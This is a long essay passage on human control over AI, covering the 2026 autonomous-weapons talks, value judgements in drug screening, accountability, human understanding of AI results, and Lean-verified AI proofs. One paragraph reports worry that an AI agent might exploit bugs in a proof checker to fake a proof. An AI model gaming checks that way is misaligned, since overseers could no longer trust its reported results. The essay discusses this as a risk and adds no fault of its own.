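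In September 2026 delegates to the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons changed the order of the words in their key phrase, settling on "control and human judgement". In a statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged them to attach "human" to both nouns. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, used the new order when he presented the result, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Supporters of the earlier phrase, including Portugal and Pakistan, worried that the new one left room for control without human involvement.

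The group removed much else before its final report. The draft limits in the previous section's table included a cap on the number of engagements and a ban on significant changes to the mission without a person, but Hankyoreh 21 found neither in the published report. Delegates also deleted a ban on using a weapon whose effects nobody could foresee and limit as the law requires, and every mention of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Russia, India and Israel had complained that terms such as "explainability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day, and Italy argued that people need to know how a system reaches its results to find its biases.

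Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the two countries also forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI. According to Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), which summarises the same report, each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

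The measures that survived look a lot like control in advance. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on scale, type of target, duration and area, and a way to switch the weapon off where feasible. The chair also pointed to a requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. This requirement is weaker than explainability but goes beyond a list of settings.

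The group's description of autonomous weapons excludes a weapon if the people planning the attack choose the specific targets and the timing. Just before the group adopted its report, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group the planners have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, according to a UN transcript. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. Applied to research, "the safe compounds among these 1,000" is a category in this sense, so the system does the selecting.

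The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and endorsed the elements, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for a new binding protocol, while the United States wanted a non-binding document. The conference told the expert group to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature" and to report in 2028 with a recommendation on whether the instrument should be binding. 日本時事新聞 notes that the word "negotiate" does not appear in the decision. Russia had said in September that human control is important but that states should choose its forms.

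The consensus text records what the least willing governments would accept, not the considered view of most governments. The campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although JURIST, a legal news service, describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Three weeks earlier, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, had voted 163 to 5 to urge the convention's members to move to negotiations.

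### Value judgements inside the research

Campaigners' arguments for human judgement rely heavily on events a commander could not have foreseen, but philosophers of science have an argument that would hold even if nothing surprising ever happened. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. Someone has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner wrote that we would demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

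Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) takes this definition from a 2000 paper by Heather Douglas.

The compounds show how much can depend on it. Suppose the system has to approve or reject each compound for trials, and a compound has probability *p* of being harmful. Let rejecting a safe compound count as a loss of 1 and approving a harmful one as a loss of *k*. The expected loss is then *k* × *p* from approving and 1 − *p* from rejecting. The system should approve only when *k* × *p* is smaller than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is below 1/(*k* + 1).

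Now take a compound with a 10% probability of harm.

| Cost of approving a harmful compound, relative to rejecting a safe one | Approve only if the probability of harm is below | Expected cost of approving at 10% | Expected cost of rejecting at 10% | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 times | 1/21, about 4.8% | 2.0 | 0.9 | Reject |
| 4 times | 1/5, or 20% | 0.4 | 0.9 | Approve |

Both rows have the same question and evidence. They differ only in how bad each mistake is judged to be, which the agency did not specify when it asked for "safe" compounds.

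The ratio can also be calculated from the threshold. A system that approves everything with less than a 5% chance of harm behaves as if a harmful approval were 19 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. At 1%, the ratio is 99. The developer may have chosen 5% because it is a familiar number, without considering the ratio, but the agency's decisions will still follow that ratio.

Medicine already has habits of this kind. Manski describes how a new treatment is commonly tested against an established one, and the established one is recommended unless the trial can reject the hypothesis that they do equally well. This puts the burden of proof on the new treatment, which may be wise for a mild rash with several good remedies but much less so for a fatal disease with none.

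Douglas's main contribution was to find the same problem earlier in the research. In one of her examples, researchers fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists later re-examined the slides and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting doubtful growths as cancer raises the risk of a false alarm, while leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real danger. Choosing a measure of harm, a way to handle missing data or a model of how risk rises with dose can involve the same trade-off.

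Suppose the system estimates a compound's risk from 50 similar drugs whose effects in patients are known. Two of them clearly damaged the liver, and another five produced test results that specialists could interpret as liver damage or not. If the system counts only the clear cases, the risk is 2 in 50, or 4%, and the compound passes the 4.8% limit. If it also counts the doubtful cases, the risk is 7 in 50, or 14%, and the compound fails. With the looser 20% limit, it passes in both cases.

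Nobody at the agency may ever hear about those five drugs. When a human toxicologist handles them, a colleague can ask her why she counted them as she did, and she may change her mind. An AI system may settle a thousand such cases using habits it learned in training that nobody has judged right for this disease.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should work out how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for monkeys but not for children, so a scientist can serve both purposes by reporting the probability that it is free of live virus, but not by simply accepting that it is.

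This suits question-setting rather well. The system would report that the compound has a 10% probability of harm, and the official would make the important value judgement by applying the limit. She could use 4.8% for a mild condition and 20% for a deadly one without running the search again.

Rudner had anticipated this move. He argued that to report a probability of 10%, a scientist must first accept the hypothesis that it is 10%, so she has already decided that her evidence is good enough. Jeffrey disagreed, because someone can be 10% confident of something without accepting a further hypothesis about her own confidence. Jeffrey may be right about the logic, but the agency receives a number rather than the scientist's confidence itself. That number came out of a long series of choices, and the five doubtful drugs can move it from 4% to 14%. Douglas's examples therefore support Rudner's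 conclusion even if Rudner's own argument for it fails.

Manski, an economist, suggests another way to avoid choosing among theories that the evidence cannot separate. Researchers can report the full range of answers compatible with the data and with assumptions they can defend. He complains that policy analysts prefer exact predictions because the public and the profession reward them, which he calls "the lure of incredible certitude". For this compound, researchers might report a risk of between 4% and 14%. An official with a 20% limit can approve it without further work. An official with a 4.8% limit now knows that her decision depends on five drugs, and she can ask someone to examine them.

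But a range depends on assumptions too. Manski acknowledges that weaker assumptions are easier to defend but give wider ranges. If the system treated all 50 drugs as poor guides to a new compound, it might report a range of 1% to 60%, which would be hard to fault but almost useless. Someone has to decide how much to assume. Just ten yes-or-no choices of this sort give 1,024 ways to run the analysis, so the system will also have to choose which of those ways are worth mentioning.

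The agency could instead state in its question how much worse one kind of error is than the other. It might ask for compounds that are safe enough for trials, "counting a harmful approval as 20 times as bad as a wrongful rejection". This adds one line to the question, and officials should make that judgement anyway. Manski notes that the economist Paul Samuelson thought economists should work out what follows from a set of value judgements, whether or not they share them. An AI system can do the same with the agency's value judgements.

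Stating the ratio determines the cut-off, but not how the system should count the doubtful cases. It could even lead the system to count the agency's caution twice. Suppose the agency sets a ratio of 9, which gives a cut-off of 10%. If each of the five doubtful drugs has an even chance of having caused real damage, the best estimate of the risk is 4.5 in 50, or 9%, and the agency should approve the compound. A system that tried to be careful by counting all five as damage would report 14% and reject it. The agency had already allowed for the seriousness of harm when it set the ratio, so the extra caution would only make it lose a compound it wanted.

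Inductive risk is therefore a strong objection to loose questions, but less so to detailed ones. An official who states the ratio, asks for the risk under different ways of counting, and looks into the compounds whose place on the list changes has made most of the value judgements that matter. The rest are those the system did not report because it did not treat them as choices. She has also done more than set the question, because she came back to examine the doubtful results.

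### Blame without power

A person can also take the blame for work she could not influence, as the collision of the John S. McCain illustrated. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, it protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the blame fell on them. They were formally in charge of the reactor, but the panel did not show them that the valve was still open. An official who reads "passed toxicity screening" beside a compound could be in the same position if the words mean only that the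 system ran the screen, not that the screen could detect the problem.

Trabucco imagines a drone that requests its operators' permission to strike a vehicle that will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. With three seconds of good conditions for the strike left, the operator is still thinking. The drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. In her story, the public argues about whether the operator had meaningful human control. Trabucco thinks people should also ask about the designers and the planner who authorised the drone to strike in remote areas.

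The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group in March that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation made the related legal argument that states need the concept of human control to determine who is responsible if a weapon's actions amount to a war crime.

The elements that governments endorsed in November could easily produce moral crumple zones. They state that nobody can transfer responsibility for these weapons to a machine, so a person must answer for what happens. But delegates had removed the requirements for traceability and explainability, which would have helped that person find out what went wrong. Moon A-young, who heads the Korean peace group PEACEMOMO and watched the talks, told Hankyoreh 21 that investigators would have a weaker basis for tracing an accident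 to its cause.

The best reply is that blame and control are separate. Trabucco argues that accountability comes after an attack and has no effect on how the weapon performs, so it cannot be part of what makes control meaningful. An institution that punishes the wrong person should change its rules on punishment, but that would not give anyone more control over the machine. Nor does the punishment prove that nobody had control, since the designers of the McCain's steering system had plenty of it.

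She is right that responsibility and performance don't always go together, but responsibility can affect performance by changing what people do beforehand. An official who knows she will answer for the shortlist has a reason to demand tests, refuse a vague report or delay the trials. The law uses this incentive when it makes manufacturers pay for defective products even if they were not careless. But a manufacturer can redesign the product. If the official has one afternoon, no budget for testing and a minister waiting for the list, the threat of blame cannot make her check anything and only ensures that someone will be blamed if a compound turns out to be harmful.

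The agency could instead match responsibility to control, following the rule of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. The developer would answer for a toxicity model that performs worse than promised, and the officials would answer for the patients they named, the cost ratio they chose and any warning they ignored. This is much fairer than holding the person who signs responsible for everything. Nobody would be to blame for some harms, though, such as a reaction that no available test could have predicted. The agency should still be able to compensate the volunteer in that case, without first finding an official to punish.

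## The view that people must also understand the results

Many complaints about question-setting depend on the AI system making worse choices than a person would, such as miscounting the five doubtful drugs or using a threshold out of habit. But the agency's system might one day be more accurate and less biased than any toxicologist. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume that this has happened throughout science, and they still conclude that people should do more than choose the questions. Hoda Heidari works on machine learning and Aydin Mohseni is a philosopher of science, both at Carnegie Mellon University.

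Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They think people would and should use its answers. People would still decide what to ask and what the answers meant for them, but nobody could explain why a vaccine worked, or carry on if the oracle disappeared. Heidari and Mohseni argue that even when people set the questions and a perfect machine answers them, science lacks human understanding that a community shares and passes on to new members, which is one of its purposes.

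A community shares this understanding, so no one person has to grasp everything. The agency's official can leave the details of the shortlist to toxicologists, as long as they understand it and she can question them.

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons to care about understanding. It is valuable in itself, it lets a community notice and correct failures, and people cannot govern a world they are unable to question. Only the last two have much to do with control. In *After science*, Evans and Duede observe that people's ability to control nature is beginning to outpace their understanding of it. A society in that position could cure more diseases every year while becoming less able to tell when its research had gone wrong.

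### What people may hand over

From this account Heidari and Mohseni derive a test with two parts:

- **Human understanding:** researchers may hand a task to AI only if people in their field can still make sense of the results, defend them and challenge them without relying on the AI, and will keep the skills this takes.
- **Human direction:** accountable people keep the judgements about which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

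Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into comprehension, critical assessment and capability retention. For the shortlist, comprehension means toxicologists can explain the system's claims, methods and limits. Critical assessment means they can challenge an entry and reject it if necessary. Capability retention means they could still screen compounds, however slowly, if the supplier withdrew the system. Heidari and Mohseni expect heavy reliance on AI to wear away critical assessment and capability retention before comprehension.

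They then apply the test to each phase of research.

| Phase | What AI may do | What people keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing questions | Suggest questions and hypotheses | The choice of which to pursue, within priorities set by the public and its institutions |
| Choosing methods | Propose methods and criticise the researchers' choice | Enough understanding of a method to judge whether it fits the problem |
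| Carrying out the work | Tasks that carry little of the understanding, such as finding papers for a review | Tasks that carry most of it, such as an ethnographer's dealings with the people she studies |
| Validation | Most checking, and the repair of routine errors | An understanding of the work and of any repair that changes a result |
| Interpretation | Offer alternative readings | The final judgement, preferably formed before consulting AI |
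| Writing | Polish and extend an argument | The argument itself, and the ability to defend every claim AI adds |
| Review by others | Check statistics, code and references, and repeat studies | The evaluation of the central argument |
| Training | Help juniors who are already competent | Practice without AI until juniors reach that point |

Each field can adapt these defaults. They still require much more of people than setting questions does, because people must also choose the methods and interpret the results. The agency could let its system run every prediction, but its scientists would have to understand the toxicity model before adopting it and decide for themselves what a borderline score means.

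Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment that supports the training rule. People learned a new programming library, and those who had AI assistance later understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding bugs. They also hadn't saved a significant amount of time. A field could therefore meet the test today and fail it in twenty years, when the people who learned without AI have retired.

### A named person for every question

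Nobody can see whether a researcher chose a question or accepted the one an AI system ranked first. Heidari and Mohseni therefore treat direction as a matter of accountability. A named person answers for each question and each conclusion, endorses it for reasons she can state, and has real authority to reject the AI's proposal. Colleagues can test this by asking her to defend the work without AI in a talk, before a grant panel or in a reply to reviewers.

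University leaders Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026) make a similar argument in *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable*. They argue that AI cannot answer for consequences, so the need for human responsibility grows as the systems become more powerful.

Under this standard, an AI system can do a good deal of the framing while a person still counts as directing the work. Heidari and Mohseni's own paper is an example. In its disclosure statement, Heidari reports that she wrote the thesis, outline and first draft without AI. But Claude, Anthropic's AI model, suggested the original wording of the two-part test, which she adopted with minor changes. Her standard allows this if she can defend the wording and was free to refuse it.

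People who put their names on a result must also understand it to answer for it. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, to which people have submitted dozens of AI-generated proofs. Several submitters admitted that they were not qualified to check the proofs they had sent in under their own names.

Asking for reasons would catch those submitters, but perhaps not someone who had memorised the AI's reasons. She might even believe she understood them. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) warns that AI tools can leave scientists thinking they understand more than they do. To test her understanding, a good examiner would ask how the results would change in a different case. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when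 they can see what follows from a theory of it without doing the exact calculation. Similarly, a toxicologist who understands the shortlist should have some idea how it would change for patients with failing kidneys before anyone runs the system again.

The authority to reject is harder to examine, because an official who has approved every proposal may have agreed with all of them or may never have been free to refuse.

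### Verified and understood findings

AI may produce correct results faster than people can understand them, so Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A verified finding is one that somebody has checked by methods the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. An understood finding is a verified one that people can also explain, defend and contest.

Physics already has a case that comes close to people verifying a result without understanding it. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes AI-designed detectors for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. Krenn and his colleagues have more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing detectors. They can calculate how each design performs, by hand or with separate software, but after half a year of study they could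 not explain why the designs work. Mathematicians are in a similar position with the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two expert bodies confirmed the proof the day after its release, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the gap:

- **Labelling:** authors who report an AI-found result state whether any human can explain why it holds.
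- **Dependence:** authors whose argument relies on a finding that nobody understands state that too.
- **Building understanding:** funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, and institutions give credit for it.
- **Priority:** researchers start with findings that would be costly or hard to reverse if they failed, that support many other findings, or that bear on what people should pursue.

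Labelling takes little effort, and it is easier to enforce than a rule about how people use AI in private, because a few questions can expose a false claim to understand a result. The dependence rule would matter a great deal to the agency because its toxicity model might rely on predicted protein structures that nobody can explain. Without the rule, an official reading the shortlist would have no way of knowing this.

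The scheme could easily fail when it comes to paying for understanding. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), an essay on pure mathematics, warns that funders will be tempted to stop paying for human comprehension once machines can generate and check results. The agency would be tempted too, since it could spend the same money on another screening run.

But how much work it takes to understand the results depends partly on which system people build. In 2017 Krenn's group found a new way to entangle photons with the help of an AI program, and says that working out the physics behind such a solution usually takes weeks. The group later built an algorithm called Theseus, which presents its solutions as simplified graphs that physicists can usually understand at once. The agency could ask for similarly clear results when it buys its next system, and might accept slightly less accurate predictions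 in return.

### Lives lost to slower science

If AI working alone could find a cure years sooner, insisting on human understanding would lead to deaths that the cure could have prevented. Heidari and Mohseni answer that their rules cover what the scientific record presents as understood, not what doctors may use. Doctors relied on general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. The agency could take a compound through trials and give it to patients while researchers were still trying to explain how it worked.

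This is a good answer for a finished treatment, but some of the delay comes earlier, because the test requires researchers to understand a method before they adopt it. If a treatment would save 2,000 lives a year, and the agency's scientists need six months to understand the unfamiliar method that would find it, about 1,000 people would die because of the delay.

Heidari and Mohseni allow researchers to suspend the requirement that people understand the results in emergencies, under four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically, researchers must disclose the suspension, and the results must get priority for later explanation. People would still set the direction throughout.

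A new pandemic would probably qualify. A common disease that kills the same number of people every year might not seem exceptional, although each death is just as bad. The democratic decision would take time too.

Heidari and Mohseni concede that a downside remains, and they think their reasons for valuing understanding justify it. Understanding might make up for the delay, for example by helping doctors work out why a drug suddenly harms one group of patients, but nobody can promise that it would save 1,000 lives. Their position is also easier to accept in some fields than in others. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the practice of science*, see a stronger case for automation in applied work, where people mainly want prediction and control, than in basic science, where they want to understand. By that reasoning, the agency could give up more understanding when it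 screens compounds than when it investigates why the disease gets worse.

### Relying on experts

Scientists also depend on things they don't personally understand. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do their statistical software's calculations by hand. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in these cases someone else does understand, and colleagues can question that person, which isn't possible if no one understands an AI system's output.

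In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, the philosopher Koskinen (2023) argues that opaque AI does not fit the usual account of trust in science. On that account, scientists who cannot check each other's work have to trust each other, and they can only trust someone who is accountable. An opaque AI system is not accountable, and there may be no person who understands everything it learned.

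Ortmann disagrees in *Of opaque oracles* (2025), using the example of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting it, as long as trustworthy researchers have properly tested its reliability in the relevant context. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) also counts AlphaFold's predictions as scientific knowledge, even though the system does not reveal the principles behind them.

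Ortmann's standard would often be enough for the agency. If its system has done well on hundreds of similar drugs, officials can reasonably act on its predictions for the next one. Heidari and Mohseni even allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge. But Ortmann's standard still requires people who understand the tests, and it gives little help with a compound unlike any the testers tried. If the system starts to fail, its past record won't show what to change, so people need some understanding to correct it.

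### An AI that knows our values

People might do well to hand over even the choice of questions to an AI system, if it understood human values perfectly. Scientists and funders now choose most questions with little input from the people affected, so a system that took account of everyone's preferences might choose better.

Some researchers would let a much less perfect system choose what to study. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) collected the views of four groups of scientists. In it, Eric Schulz and his co-authors argued that if an AI system had a record of picking fruitful topics, scientists should let it pick them, within ethical and legal limits.

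Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI systems that propose research agendas, but they follow the philosopher Philip Kitcher in holding that people settle what matters by deliberating about it. Values, in their view, are not fixed facts for a machine to discover. They compare this to an election, where an AI system's prediction could not replace the vote even if it were certain to be right, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

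The comparison between predicting a vote and holding one makes a persuasive case that people must choose for the decision to be legitimately theirs. It cannot show that they must choose in order to get good questions, because the prediction and the vote produce the same winner. A patient waiting for a treatment would get the same research either way, and might not care much about how the questions were chosen.

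It also fits some choices better than others. An election binds the people who voted for the loser, so they need a fair procedure. National research priorities are similar because they determine how everyone's money is spent, but a chemist's choice of her next experiment is different. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate many routine choices if they keep control of the standards and the authority to overrule.

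In another contribution to Binz and colleagues, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman come closer to showing that human choice is necessary. They want people to keep two parts of science, deciding what to work on and understanding nature, however capable AI becomes. They point out that aligning a system with people's current views is different from letting it govern how those views change. Psychiatrists once treated homosexuality as a disorder. A system that served their values perfectly might have kept looking for a cure, and people might have had fewer occasions to ask whether there was anything to treat.

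If the perfect AI had acted on its forecast and left people out, the arguments it had forecast might never have happened. This is a problem even if, as a defender could say, the AI would have foreseen the change of mind.

Heidari and Mohseni also have a more practical argument. They assume that AI is good at science but not that it shares human aims, and a system can know exactly what people want without pursuing it. Until someone can independently confirm a system's aims, people need to judge its proposals. This makes human choice necessary only while the doubt lasts. It also requires people who understand the proposals well enough to notice a bad one, so voting on them would not be enough.

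### Control as a matter of degree

Understanding comes in degrees, and control may too. On that basis, Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, adapts tracking and tracing to research. A method or instrument meets his tracking condition when it responds to the standards that scientists in the field accept. It meets the tracing condition when at least one scientist can explain, by those standards, how it reached its result. The polymerase chain reaction, a routine laboratory technique for copying DNA, meets both conditions at every step. The more fully a method meets them, the more "epistemic control" scientists have.

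Ratti developed the idea in response to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who worried that computers were pushing people away from the centre of science. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to someone if, given the kind of being she is, she cannot know everything relevant about it. A neural network builds its own internal representation of its subject, spreading each feature across many units that also help represent other features. Parts of that representation may match no human concept, so scientists cannot translate it into their own terms.

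How much opacity matters depends on who lacks understanding. Boge and Paul Grünke added the category of fundamental opacity, for processes that nobody can fully know. A process that is opaque only to the official need not worry Heidari and Mohseni, since the official can ask a colleague, but a fundamentally opaque one leaves the whole community with a gap in its understanding. According to a 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber, opacity can also be a trade-off between the value of a result and the time and money needed to check the steps behind it, and human minds are often opaque to each other in the same way.

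Ratti first replies to Humphreys that opacity reduces control only for some goals. Biologists who want to explain a cancer look for its mechanism, meaning the parts involved and how they act on one another. This explanation has to be simple enough for people to follow, but machine-learning models tend to do better with more features. Ratti and a colleague concluded that biologists cannot turn such a model into a mechanism. But if biologists only want to sort tumours into molecular types, they can check whether the model meets their standards by comparing its classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, without knowing how it works inside.

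The agency's shortlist is much more like sorting tumours, while the project on why the disease gets worse needs a mechanism. But Ratti may be a little too confident about classification. He mentions that a network can classify cancer images using non-medical information left in them by mistake. If the test images contain the same information, the comparison will not reveal the problem.

His other answer is that scientists design these systems and make choices that reflect their own standards. One of his examples is how to score a classifier. For a classifier that detects tumours, precision, *P*, is the share of the cases it calls tumours that are tumours, and recall, *R*, is the share of tumours it finds. A common score combines them as (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*), where a larger β gives more weight to recall. Suppose a laboratory has two models to choose from.

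| Model | Precision | Recall | Score with β = 0.5 | Score with β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Model A is the better choice if false alarms are the greater worry, and model B is better if missed tumours are. Whoever sets β therefore chooses the model. Ratti is right that a scientist who sets β has some control, however opaque the chosen model is.

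But an AI system that runs the whole project may set β itself. Ratti describes one design task that is already moving to machines. Psychiatrists used to help choose the features a model would learn from, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex, but networks can now construct their own features, which may mean nothing to a psychiatrist. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* notes that people still select the data, adjust the settings and decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation, but predicts that AI will soon be able to complete the whole cycle with little human help.

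The argument about goals still holds after this change, because biologists can compare tumour classes with laboratory measurements no matter who built the classifier. The argument about design is harder to defend. Even if the AI system's choices reflect the standards of the human scientists it learned from, tracking also requires those choices to change when the standards do. The laboratory could test this by telling the system that missing a tumour is now much worse, and seeing whether it raises β. If it does, that choice still tracks the scientists' standards even though none of them made it. But the scientists could only think of this test if they knew that β was a choice, and a system that designs a whole study makes many such choices.

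## Does a question determine its answer?

Who makes such choices matters more when the question leaves more room for them. If a question settles what counts as a correct answer, the person who asks it controls a good deal, and the system's habits hardly matter. But whoever does the work picks the answer when the question allows several. The case for control through questions is strongest in mathematics, where a computer can now check a proof step by step against the statement it is supposed to prove.

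### Proofs that a computer can check

An ordinary proof has to convince expert readers, who sometimes miss mistakes. A formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics so that software can check it, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Its users write the statement of a theorem in code and then write the proof separately. They can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Until recently, people did most of this work themselves. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

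On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the joint statement that confirmed the proof the next day, gives four grounds:

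- The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem the code proves with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

A bug in a checker could still let a false proof through. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one to avoid the effort of a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He built one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, and that checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

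Alpöge and Claude could prove the hypothesis any way they liked, but they could not get a false statement past the proof checker. Nobody had to trust their motives or follow their reasoning, because a formal proof does not depend on readers to find its errors, as an ordinary proof does. On the same day, another mathematician posted a human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, and Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

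### What a correct proof leaves open

Someone still has to make sure the formal statement means what people intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician formalising a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Buzzard writes a version for the "natural numbers" that looks right and compiles. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

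People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited the theorem to numbers below ten, Lean would accept a valid proof even though it didn't establish the intended theorem.

Checking the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it. This is reasonable up to a point, since leaving a group off the list would make the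 theorem false and impossible to prove. But a proof would not expose a definition of "simple group" that was too narrow, because a narrower theorem is easier to prove. People chose this problem, but AI wrote much of the formal question as well as the answer.

OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical results in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code might assume a computer had checked the main theorem.

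Even a carefully written question can miss what people wanted to know. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and there is a $1 million prize for settling whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof, with a Lean version, that it can when an outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seemed to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. In November the mathematicians Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced that they had closed the loophole with AI's help, as Shaw reported in *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof* (2026). Mathematicians had more than two decades to notice any gap between the prize's wording and its purpose, while an official with a new question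 would not have that time.

A theorem's statement also leaves open how to prove it. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem follows an account of the argument from 1995, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains, and not the modern proof that Buzzard is working on. Both prove the same theorem, but Buzzard has no plans to stop. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so a formal proof is valuable only for what people can do with it, and they expect little further use for the 13 million lines of Anthropic's proof. In an earlier case, an AI company formalised a result on packing spheres, and the mathematicians already working on it found it easier to throw the code away and start again than to clean it up. They also praise some AI results, such as OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, which other mathematicians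 have since built on.

How much the route to an answer matters depends on what people want from the answer. A mathematician whose theorem assumes the Riemann hypothesis can now use the theorem without knowing why the hypothesis is true. One who hoped the proof would supply new methods depends on the ideas Alpöge and Claude happened to use, and extracting those will take time. The proof also isn't a pure example of question-setting. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). OpenAI's October results are much closer to pure question-setting, since most came from a single prompt.

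Formal proofs guarantee less when the subject is a working machine. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) had AI design a new protocol for keeping copies of data consistent on computers in different places. The work took around 24 hours and cost about $200. A proof in Lean shows that the protocol "as modeled" is safe, which roughly means that the copies never give contradictory answers. The proof does not cover whether users' requests eventually get a response, so a system that never responded would also count as safe.

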